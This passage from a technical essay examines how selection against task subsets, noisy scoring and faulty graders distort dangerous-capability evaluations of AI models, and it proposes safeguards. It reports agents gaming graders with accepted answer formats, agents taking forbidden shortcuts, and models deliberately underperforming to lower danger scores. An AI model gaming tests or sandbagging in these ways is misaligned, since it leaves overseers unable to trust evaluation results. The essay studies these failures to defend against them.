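In the first row, the score on the 50 search tasks almost exactly matched the full score for the original agent, but was 7.3 points too high for the best evolved one. Selecting agents on the search tasks should produce this kind of overestimate. The search score rose by 24 points and the full score by 16.5, so more than two thirds of the gain carried over to the full benchmark. The full benchmark includes the search tasks, so the 7.3-point gap understates the difference between the evolved agent's scores on the search tasks and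 on the rest. If that agent solved the same 19 search tasks in the full run, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%.

One run is weak evidence, however. For an agent at this level, a random 50-task subset has a standard error of about 5.8 points, so a 7.3-point gap wouldn't be surprising even without selection. The first stage was even noisier. An agent that solves 30.7% of all Polyglot tasks has only about a one-in-six chance of solving at least five of ten chosen at random. The winner must have been lucky at that stage or better at those ten tasks than at the rest.

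Most of the improvement was still real. The best version evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, although the search had never used Polyglot. The version evolved on Polyglot solved only slightly more, and it raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%.

The Mendel Gödel Machine shows no gap, possibly because its search selected less strongly. The search made 24 new versions on a budget of 200 task attempts, about eight per version, so it had little chance to fit the 60-task set as a whole. The final score was also so high that the subset could have overstated it by only a few points.

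Under the same budget, a rival method reached 77.9% on the 60 Polyglot tasks, but its agent's score on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then fell from 16.7% to 13.3%. A drop that small could be due to chance. The method comes from *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025), which warns against choosing agents by their current scores alone. In two earlier systems, the measures used to choose agents correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with how well the agents' descendants eventually did.

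The largest gap in the table is on TerminalWorld, where the search score rose by 49.5 points but the score on the separate tasks rose by only 7.3, or three more tasks out of 41. The original agent solved 25 of the separate tasks. Four versions of it with high search scores solved 24, 25, 26 and 27, so one did worse than the original. A harness that combined their changes solved 28.

This selection was stronger than choosing among finished systems, because the search made many of its changes in response to failures on the search tasks. The search also tested versions on changing subsets of tasks, so some of the rise in scores may come from differences between the subsets.

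In the browser experiment, by contrast, the search score roughly doubled by the middle of the run, and the final score on the real tasks rose by 49.5 points. The original harness was built for coding, and many of its browser runs used forbidden shortcuts, which the researchers counted as failures. The evolved harness worked through the applications properly and checked that its changes had been saved, which helped on nearly every kind of task. A search on imperfect tasks can therefore produce a large real gain if it finds a fix that applies broadly. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the equivalent would be training that removes the dangerous skill itself.

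*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter series of stages. On SWE-bench Verified, agent versions attempted 10 tasks, then 50 meant to match the full benchmark's difficulty, and only the top two went on to the full set. The best solved 71.0% of the full set, but the researchers had switched to a stronger language model partway through, so evolution wasn't the only cause of the improvement. On Polyglot, the search used 10 tasks and the researchers kept 50 others for testing. The reported score of 88.3% may include the search tasks, because it matches 53 out of 60 and isn't possible with one attempt at each of 50 tasks.

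### Does more searching make the real result worse?

Prolonged selection on a proxy can make the real result decline, as well as exaggerate improvements. *EliteTable* (2026) reports one possible case from a search for programs that control simulated machines. The search tested each program on ten random starting conditions, and the researchers tested the winners on 100 others. On four control problems, every final winner did better on the 100 conditions than the winner from the first generation. On another problem, swinging up a two-part pendulum, the search scores rose but the median change on the 100 conditions was negative.

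Scores on held-out tasks did not decline in other searches. In *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026), they rose at every recorded stage of the runs shown. In one run, accuracy on 900 held-out data-science problems rose from 69% for the starting agent to 86% for the winner.

*AIRA_2* (2026) studies agents that do machine-learning research for up to 72 hours. Test performance deteriorated over long searches when the agents reported their own scores, but kept improving when the researchers scored every solution on a fixed set of data that the agents couldn't see. Choosing solutions on that hidden set was almost as good as choosing them on data the search had never used. So at least part of the decline seen in earlier work came from unreliable scoring, not from selection on a fixed test. For dangerous-capability evaluations, this supports keeping the task subset hidden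 and having someone other than the developer run it.

### Lucky attempts and faulty marking

A subset can represent the full suite perfectly and still mislead if each attempt is partly random. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied seven methods for improving an agent by changing its instructions, notes or harness. For two of the methods, they retested every version from eight runs on the same tasks, with eight attempts per task instead of one. Scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points during the runs, but in the retests the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

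All or nearly all of the apparent improvement had therefore come from lucky attempts. Better task selection could not have prevented this, because the tasks were the same both times. The searches kept accepting whichever version had just scored well, so the luck built up from round to round.

Zeng and colleagues also tested how well a single attempt could identify the better of two sets of advice for an agent. They wrote 100 sets and tried them on 11 command-line tasks. The set that did better on the first attempt was the better one in 49.7% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. Language models that read the full record of each attempt did no better. The sets did differ in quality, but by too little to detect from one attempt.

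A developer who tests 20 versions of a model once each and keeps the one with the lowest danger score can check whether that low score was luck by running the version again on the same tasks. Unlike running the full suite, this adds only a little computing to the original test.

Repetition doesn't help if the marking is faulty. On some benchmarks, the methods improved scores by 10 to 40 points, far more than luck could explain. Zeng and colleagues looked for the instruction most responsible for the gain and added only that sentence to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, it reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. This sentence typically told the agent to use the one answer format that the marking program accepted, or exploited a difference from the official test. After the researchers repaired the marking, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

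Running all the tasks would not have exposed this either, because the same faulty program marks them all. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the fault could work in reverse. A model that learned to give correct answers in a form the program rejects would look safer on both the subset and the full suite, although its skills had not changed.

### Training against a learned score

Language-model developers often train on a proxy called a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as this optimization gets stronger. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. The researchers trained proxy reward models on its judgements, optimized answers for the proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. This let them measure the true goal at every stage, although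 that goal was itself a model's output.

They compared two kinds of optimization. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, which leaves the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it writes answers the proxy scores highly. To put both on one scale, the researchers used the divergence K, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers is from the original one. K is zero if nothing has changed, and for best-of-n selection it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √K, the gain in the gold score followed these curves:

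best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α measures the early gain and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the first formula, picking the best of 10 answers raises the gold score by 0.83. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers, then falls to 0.83 with 8,192. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who saw only that score would not see that the gold score had peaked.

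Independent, bell-shaped errors would not cause such a decline, so the reward models must have made a more harmful kind of error that became common among the answers they scored highest.

Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n selection to produce the same gain or decline, but the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for both. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Larger language models gained less, but their proxy scores overstated the gold score by about as much as smaller models' did.

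*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences between answers, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts to measure success, and the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods well too. Smaller models, and models allowed to change less, relied more on simple features such as answer length.

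Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a proxy can be optimized, given the data it was trained on. They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a much larger one. They then looked for the best gold score they could get by using each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers.

The best gain grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The paper's theory implies that the divergence K should grow only about as fast as ln M. Optimizing further than that mostly exploits the proxy's errors.

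No one has derived a similar rule for task subsets, but a predictor built on 15 reference models would probably become unreliable after very little optimization against it. Unlike a reward model, a plain subset score has a guaranteed connection to the goal, because its tasks are part of the full suite. If 20 of 200 tasks are in the subset and a model stops solving ten of those, its full score falls by at least 5 points unless it improves elsewhere. But the connection is weak, and improvements on the other 180 tasks can easily outweigh the loss.

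### Lowering a danger score

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers selected or trained for high scores. Selection among noisy scores works the same way when low scores are wanted, but training may not. A model can lower its score simply by refusing, giving up early or making a mistake, whereas raising it requires solving more tasks or finding a flaw in the marking. Experiments that aimed for high scores may therefore understate how easily training could produce a misleadingly low danger score.

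Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Researchers have often judged it by scores on hazardous-knowledge questions such as WMDP. A lower score may mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model no longer produces it when asked such questions. Later audits found that low scores could overstate how much these methods had removed. One warning sign is a score well below 25%, the result of guessing on four-option questions, because a model can consistently score that low only if it still has some information about the right answers.

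An evaluator needs tests that were not used in training to tell whether the capability changed or only the score. If the capability has fallen, the model should also do worse on new questions, other question formats and practical tasks that need the same knowledge. If only the original score falls, the training has probably changed how the model responds to that test.

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI said that it had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The company removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

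Removing training material is more likely than refusal training to change a capability, because the model never practises the skill. But removing it lowered K3.1 Pro's score by only 9.5 points, and the model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor. General programming skill probably accounts for much of that increase. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so whatever K3's base had learned about attacks probably remained.

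These figures don't measure how much hacking ability fell overall. That would require testing versions trained with and without the material on a wider set of cyber tasks that Moonshot had not used to guide the change. Outside testers can run such tasks on the released model, but only Moonshot can measure the effect of the removal unless it also shares the version that scored 90.5%.

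## Updating the subset as the models change

A subset that predicts well can become misleading once developers choose models by its score. Coevolution is supposed to prevent this by replacing the tasks when their predictions go wrong. The best evidence that this works comes from searches for formulas, where there are millions of candidates and each full evaluation takes a fraction of a second. Evaluators of frontier models would have only a few full results a year with which to update the subset, so they would need other safeguards as well.

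### Fixed and changing subsets compared

Drahosova and colleagues ran four versions of the same evolutionary search, 100 times each, on the five regression functions that Šikulová and Sekanina had used. A run succeeded if it found a formula close enough to the right value at at least 96% of the 200 data points. The versions differed only in which data points they used to score candidate formulas.

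| Points used for scoring | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 5% | 27% |
| 12 random points, fixed | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 3% |
| 12 coevolved points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 43% |
| Coevolved points, varying number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |

The fixed subset was good enough for the two easiest functions but did clearly worse than full evaluation on F3 and F5. A formula that is right at 80% of all the points has a 7% chance of being right at all 12 randomly chosen points, and a long search tries millions of formulas. Once a formula is right at all 12, improving it elsewhere can't raise its score. A developer who keeps adjusting a model against the same few tasks could run into the same problem, though with far fewer attempts.

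Better prediction can't fully explain why the coevolved subsets succeeded, because scoring on all 200 points involves no prediction error and still failed in 95% of runs on F4. The changing points probably also helped the search escape from dead ends, as Drahošová suggests. That doesn't help a safety evaluator, who is trying to measure a model rather than improve it.

The two 12-point versions also differ in two ways, since the coevolved points were both chosen for accuracy and replaced during the run. The comparison doesn't include a well-chosen fixed set, which would have separated these effects. The fourth version also used more points on the hard functions. Wiglasz and Drahosova describe an earlier form of it in *Plastic Fitness Predictors Coevolved with Cartesian Programs*, where the subsets settled at around 52 points for F4 and 25 for F5, but only 6 or 7 for F1 and F2. Twelve fixed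 points may have been too few for F4, and nobody tested a fixed set of 52.

The percentages depend on the set-up. Šikulová and Sekanina had succeeded in every run on F4 and F5 with 12 coevolved points and a slightly stricter target. The order of the four versions is therefore more informative than the size of the gaps between them.

Changing the test cases can help even when they are chosen at random. In an older experiment, reported in *Methods for Evolving Robust Programs*, Panait and Luke compared six ways of sampling test cases on four problems, with 50 runs for each. One method drew a random set at the start and kept it, and another drew a new random set in every generation. The second ranked higher on three of the four problems, and the fixed set was not among the best methods on any. Since both methods sampled at random, the advantage must have come from changing the cases. Coevolution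 that rewarded hard cases, as Hillis's did, was among the best methods on two problems and the worst on the other two.

### A warning signal and rules for resizing

The version with a varying number of points checks its own predictions. Whenever the best subset score improves, or after 5,000 generations without an update, the program runs the leading formula on all 200 points. It then calculates the inaccuracy

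I = f̂ / f

where f̂ is the formula's subset score and f is its full score. It also calculates the speed of the search, v, which is the change in the leader's full score since the last update divided by the number of generations. Finally, it applies the first of these rules that fits:

| Condition | New size of the subset | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| I is above 2.7 | 1.20 times the old size | The subset overrates the leader |
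| v is between −0.001 and 0.001 | 0.90 times | The search is stuck, and a smaller subset may shake it loose |
| v is below 0 | 0.96 times | The search is probably leaving a dead end |
| v is above 0 and at most 0.1 | 1.07 times | Good progress calls for better predictions |
| v is above 0.1 | No change | |

If the leading formula is right at all 20 points in the subset but at only 70 of the 200 points overall, then I is 1/0.35, or 2.9, and the subset grows to 24 points. If it were right at 80 of the 200, I would be 2.5 and the first rule would not apply, although the subset score would still be 60 percentage points too high. Such a loose threshold was enough for this search because the final result received a full check. Wiglasz and Drahosova's earlier version used the absolute difference between the two scores instead of the ratio, and it succeeded in 99% of runs on F4 and 87% on F5.

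The alarm goes off when the subset overrates the leader. A safety evaluator would need it to go off when the subset underrates a model (I below 1), because a developer looking for a low danger score will tend to pick such a model. The ratio also doesn't show whether the error moves a model across a threshold. In the earlier example of a model with a full score of 54% and a subset score of 46%, I is 0.85, which looks harmless, but the subset puts the model below a 50% threshold that its full score exceeds. An evaluator would do better to measure the error in percentage points and compare it with her safety margin. She also has no reason to copy the rules that shrink the subset, since their purpose is to help the search.

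But she should copy the practice of measuring the subset's error on the search's current top candidate, because that error shows how far selection has exploited the subset's mistakes. The error on a random candidate would only show how well the subset predicts in general.

Yo and de Jong (2019), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, use another measure, the correlation between subset scores and full scores across many solutions. A falling correlation would be a sign that the subset was getting worse at ranking models. But the correlation can be perfect even if the subset scores every model 10 points too low, so evaluators would also need to check the size and direction of the errors.

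Updates can also be too frequent, which is why the coevolved searches bred only one generation of predictors for every hundred generations of formulas. Similarly, if one model version scores 40% on January's tasks and the next scores 36% on February's, a team comparing them can't tell whether the model or the test has changed. The team can solve this by running the older version on the new tasks, if it still has that version.

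### New test cases in every generation

More recent methods do without a second population. In random down-sampling, the program draws a new small set of test cases each generation and scores all the candidates on it. Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, tested this on regression problems, using 10% of the training cases at a time, or 7 of 70 on their synthetic problems.

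Such experiments usually let the down-sampled search run for more generations, since each generation takes less computing. Geiger and colleagues instead gave every search 2,000 generations, so the down-sampled searches made only a tenth as many evaluations. They still often matched or beat full evaluation on new data, but the benefit depended on the problem. On one synthetic problem, full evaluation did better with 5 variables, while down-sampling did better with 25 or 50, most of which were irrelevant.

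Geiger and colleagues found that down-sampling usually reduced the gap between training and test error, probably because the changing cases made it harder for formulas to fit chance patterns in the training data. The seven-case subsets also didn't decide the final result, because in every generation the program recorded the formula with the lowest error on all the training cases. A developer could do the equivalent by guiding development with changing subsets and choosing the final model by its full score.

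Using new cases in every generation worked here, even though frequent updates spoiled the coevolved search. Population size may explain the difference. Geiger and colleagues kept 500 formulas, so a good one could survive an unlucky draw or leave many similar copies. Šikulová and Sekanina's search kept only the best formula and its 12 altered copies, so one misleading subset could erase its progress. A developer with a handful of model versions is closer to Šikulová and Sekanina's search.

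Random draws can leave out important cases for many generations. Boldi, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection*, therefore choose cases that differ from one another:

1. Every k generations, the program picks 1% of the population at random, or 10 programs out of 1,000, and runs them on all the training cases.
2. For each pair of cases, it counts how many of the 10 programs solved one case and failed the other. This is the distance between the two cases.
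3. It puts a random case in the subset, then repeatedly adds the case that is farthest from its nearest neighbour in the subset.

In the six-task example, the distance between tasks 4 and 5 is zero, because model C solved both and the other trainers solved neither. If the method starts with task 1, which all four trainers solved, it next adds task 6, which none of them solved, and then task 3. The subset {1, 3, 6} has an average error of 0.125 on the trainers, the same as the two-task subset {2, 5}. Model E solves all three tasks, so {1, 3, 6} overrates it, which is a better mistake in a danger test than missing it completely, as {2, 5} did.

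The method is less helpful if a suite contains many unsolved tasks. These tasks all have the same record of failures, so the distance between any two of them is zero. The program picks one and adds no others until every remaining task has the same record as one already in the subset, then fills the remaining places at random.

*Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (Boldi, Bao and colleagues, 2023) compared random and informed subsets on six small programming problems. Each subset contained 10 of 200 training cases, and every run had the same budget of 60 million program executions. The table shows how many of 50 runs produced a program that solved all the training cases and all 1,000 unseen ones. These runs used lexicase selection, which picks parents by considering one training case at a time in random order instead of adding up the scores.

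| Problem | All 200 cases | 10 random cases | 10 informed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count Odds | 11 | 10 | 49 |
| Fizz Buzz | 5 | 32 | 45 |
| Fuel Cost | 22 | 40 | 41 |
| Small or Large | 16 | 42 | 38 |
| Middle Character | 16 | 30 | 26 |
| Scrabble Score | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Informed choice made a large difference on Count Odds and a smaller one on Fizz Buzz. On the other four problems, the difference between informed and random cases was not significant. With tournament selection, which picks the candidate with the best total score from a random group, the difference was significant only on the Small or Large problem, with groups of 5 or 10 candidates but not 30. An evaluator who adds the results into a single score may therefore gain little from choosing varied tasks.

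These experiments measured whether the search found a working program, not how closely the subset scores matched the full scores. A subset chosen for variety can also misrepresent the suite. If 150 of 200 tasks are nearly identical and easy, a varied subset will contain only a few of them, and its plain average will be too low. The evaluator would have to weight the tasks or fit a regression to correct this.

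### Test sets that preserve every comparison

de Jong and Pollack, in *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, prove that a limited set of tests can sometimes do as well as all possible tests. Their result concerns comparisons between solutions. One model dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. Let G(a, e) be the result of model a on test e. A set of tests E is complete for a group of models if, for every two models a and b in the group,

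if some possible test e has G(a, e) > G(b, e), then some test e′ in E has G(a, e′) > G(b, e′).

A set of tests is complete if, whenever any test would show that one model does better than another, some test in the set shows it too. De Jong and Pollack prove that comparing models by dominance on a complete set gives the same results as comparing them on the underlying skills. They assume that one model is better than another at some skill if and only if it does better on some test. One test for each ordered pair of models is enough, so n models need at most n² tests.

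For the four trainers in the six-task example, {2, 3, 4} is complete. Task 4 separates C from the other three, task 3 separates A from B and D, and task 2 separates B from D. The subset {2, 5} isn't complete, because A and B get the same results on it even though A solves one more of the six tasks.

The guarantee fails when model E is added. On the full suite, neither C nor E dominates the other, since C solves tasks 2 and 5, which E fails, and E solves task 6, which C fails. But on {2, 3, 4}, C solves all three tasks and E solves only two, so C appears to dominate. Adding task 6 fixes the subset, but the evaluator would know to add it only after seeing E solve it. De Jong, in *The challenge of accurate evaluation*, says the result holds "for any given set of candidate solutions", so it does not cover models added later.

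With 20 reference models there are 380 ordered pairs, so the theorem's limit on the size of a complete set is higher than the number of tasks in a 200-task suite. The actual set may be much smaller, since one task can separate many pairs. A complete set also preserves comparisons but not scores. On {2, 3, 4}, C scores 100% instead of 83%, so the set could put C on the wrong side of a danger threshold even though it compares C correctly with every other trainer.

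The subset has to grow when new models arrive. De Jong's *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* describes a stored collection of solutions and tests that never gets worse as both change and can accept any improvement the tests can detect. For frontier models, detecting an improvement would still require running the new model on tasks outside the current subset.

### The cost of updating for frontier models

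Suppose an evaluator receives 40 candidate models and versions a year and has a subset that takes a tenth of the resources of the full suite. She runs every candidate on the subset and picks 8 at random for the full suite. Boldi, Briesch and colleagues give a formula for the cost of such a scheme as a share of the cost of full evaluation:

r + ρ(1 − r)/k

Here r is the size of the subset as a share of the full suite, ρ is the share of candidates that also get the remaining tasks, and k is the number of rounds between these audits. With r = 0.1, ρ = 0.2 and k = 1, the share is 0.28, so the evaluator uses the equivalent of 11.2 full runs instead of 40.

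In their experiments, the audits were a tiny share of the total, because 10 programs out of 1,000 were enough. For frontier models, the 8 audits make up nearly two thirds of the total. If the developer releases 5 of the 40 candidates and the evaluator also runs the full suite on each of them, about 4 of the 5 won't already have been audited, which brings the total to about 14.8 full runs. Models that the screen flags would add more runs, and so would 15 or 20 reference models without existing results.

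The basic scheme saves about $230,000 a year if each run costs $8,000, the earlier estimate for a suite of 80 cyber tasks. Like any screen, it is more worthwhile when staff and time are scarce than when it saves only computing.

Eight audits give a rough estimate of the subset's average error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of 8 will usually be within about 2.5 points of the average for all 40 models. The audits are much worse at finding individual missed models. If one of the 40 is a missed model, the audits have a 20% chance of including it, and if two are, they have a 36% chance of including at least one.

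Šikulová and Sekanina also used eight trainers, so an evaluator who gets eight audit results a year would replace a set of that size only once a year. Their search could replace trainers many times in one run. If a developer changes its training method halfway through the year, only about four of the evaluator's eight results will concern the new kind of model by the end of the year. Until then, she'll be updating the subset mostly with models that are out of date.

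She also can't use the same audit both to improve a subset and to prove that the improved subset is accurate. *Phylogeny-Informed Interaction Estimation Accelerates Co-Evolutionary Learning* avoids this problem by testing 200 random pairings that it doesn't use in its estimates. An evaluator with 8 audits can hardly set any aside for testing alone. Instead, she can use each audited model first to check the current subset and then to build the next one. This checks only the old subset, so she has to wait for the next audits to learn whether the new one is better.

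That paper also suggests which models to audit. It estimates untested results from those of close relatives, and in a simple number game the estimates were more accurate when the program tested each solution against its opponents' parents than when it tested random groups against each other. So an evaluator could run the full suite on each base model from which a developer derives many versions. But a version trained to lower its danger score differs from its base in the respect that matters, so the base's result can't confirm that the version is safe.

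### Other safeguards

An evaluator who updates the subset remains behind the developer, because she can correct errors only after seeing them. Other safeguards work differently, but each stops only some kinds of selection.

| Safeguard | Choosing among finished versions | Tuning after each score | Training on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full suite for every released model | Removes the subset's error from the decision | Same, unless the team also tunes on the full score | Exposes training on the subset, but not on the whole suite |
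| Secret tasks | No protection | Little protection | Prevents direct training |
| New tasks drawn after the choice | Removes the bias but adds noise | Same | Exposes training on the old tasks |
| Random audits of models | Measure the average error, but usually miss the chosen model | Same | Same |
| Limited feedback | Little protection | Slows it down | No protection if the tasks are known |

#### Full runs for chosen models

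The simplest protection is to give the full suite to every model that a developer wants to release. The release decision then depends on its full score, however lucky the model was on the subset. The subset still saves work on the candidates that the developer never releases. Boldi, Bao and colleagues do the same in their experiments. When a program solves every case in the subset, they test it on the whole training set and continue the search if it fails.

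Evolutionary searches that replace full evaluations with a low-compute simulation use similar precautions. Some run the real evaluation on a few candidates in every generation, often including the best ones, and others run it on the whole population every few generations. *Phylogeny-Informed Interaction Estimation* describes a third approach, in which a solution inherits its parents' average score and gets a real evaluation only when that estimate falls outside a confidence interval. For frontier models, this would mean running the full suite whenever a version's predicted score was too uncertain or too far from its predecessor's.

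A full run doesn't help if the suite itself is misleading or if the model deliberately underperforms on all of it. Repeated full runs can also introduce selection. A developer that submits another model each time one fails is selecting on the full score, which is more reliable than the subset score but still depends on luck in the individual attempts.

#### Secret tasks and fresh tasks

A developer can pick the version with the lowest score even if the tasks are secret. Changing the tasks regularly gives more protection, because a version that scored low by chance on one subset is unlikely to score as low on the next. A 200-task suite provides ten separate subsets of 20 before any task is reused.

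If the evaluator draws new tasks before the developer compares its versions, the developer can still choose a version whose score on those tasks is too low. If she draws them at random after the developer has committed to one model, that choice can't have favoured errors on the new tasks. In the earlier pool of 100 models, the model with the lowest subset score averaged 37.5% on the subset and 42% on the full suite. Fifty fresh tasks from the rest of the suite would give about 42% on average, without the selection bias. Their standard error would be about 6 points, however, so with a threshold of 40%, a model with a full score of 42% would still score below the threshold more than one time in three. The evaluator therefore needs a margin for the noise.

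Frequent changes also make scores hard to compare over time. If a model solves 30% of the suite, its scores on two random 20-task subsets typically differ by about 14 points. Evaluators can use results from reference models to correct for the part of this difference that all models share.

#### Correcting predicted scores with audits

Random audits allow the evaluator to correct the average prediction for a whole group of models. If she has N models and audits n of them, then

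corrected average = (1/N) Σ f̂ᵢ, summed over all N models, + (1/n) Σ (fⱼ − f̂ⱼ), summed over the n audited models.

Suppose the 40 candidates average 32% on the subset, and the 8 audited models score on average 4 points higher on the full evaluation than on the subset. The corrected average is then 36%. Because the audits are random, the correction is right on average even if the subset is poor. AIPW applies the same reasoning to randomly chosen tasks.

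The correction doesn't fix the prediction for a model that a developer has selected. In the pool where the lowest scorer was underrated by 4.5 points, the average error over all the models was zero, so the audits would on average leave the predictions unchanged. To correct the selected model's score, the evaluator needs to know how much the errors vary, and eight audits give only a rough estimate of that. If she measures a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 6 points.

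If she also runs the full suite on the model the developer picked, she should leave that result out of the average error. The developer picked that model partly because the subset underrated it, so including it would overstate the subset's error on ordinary models.

#### Limited feedback

Tuning depends on feedback, so another option is to tell developers less. *The Ladder* proposes this for machine-learning competitions. A participant sees a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set amount, and otherwise sees the old best again. Small lucky gains can't add up because the participant never learns of them. In a danger test, the evaluator would report a new score only if it was, say, at least 3 points lower than the developer's previous lowest.

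The reusable holdout is a related method in which the developer can practise on an open set of tasks as much as it likes, while the evaluator keeps a second set hidden. When the developer asks for a score, a program compares the results on both sets. If they are close, it returns the score on the open set, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden tasks. If they differ by more than a tolerance, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. The evaluator allows a limited number of these noisy scores and then replaces the hidden tasks.

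Both methods suit test sets with thousands of examples. With 50 tasks in each set, a model that solves half of them would typically score about 10 percentage points higher on one set than on the other by chance. The tolerance would have to be larger than that, so the evaluator would miss a good deal of real overfitting. Either method could work better on large question sets, such as those on hazardous knowledge, than on long cyber tasks.

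A developer who learns only whether each version passed can still release the most capable version that did. In the earlier pool of 100, the model chosen this way was often one the subset had missed. To prevent this, the evaluator could limit how many versions a developer may submit, or run the full suite on the version the developer chooses to release.
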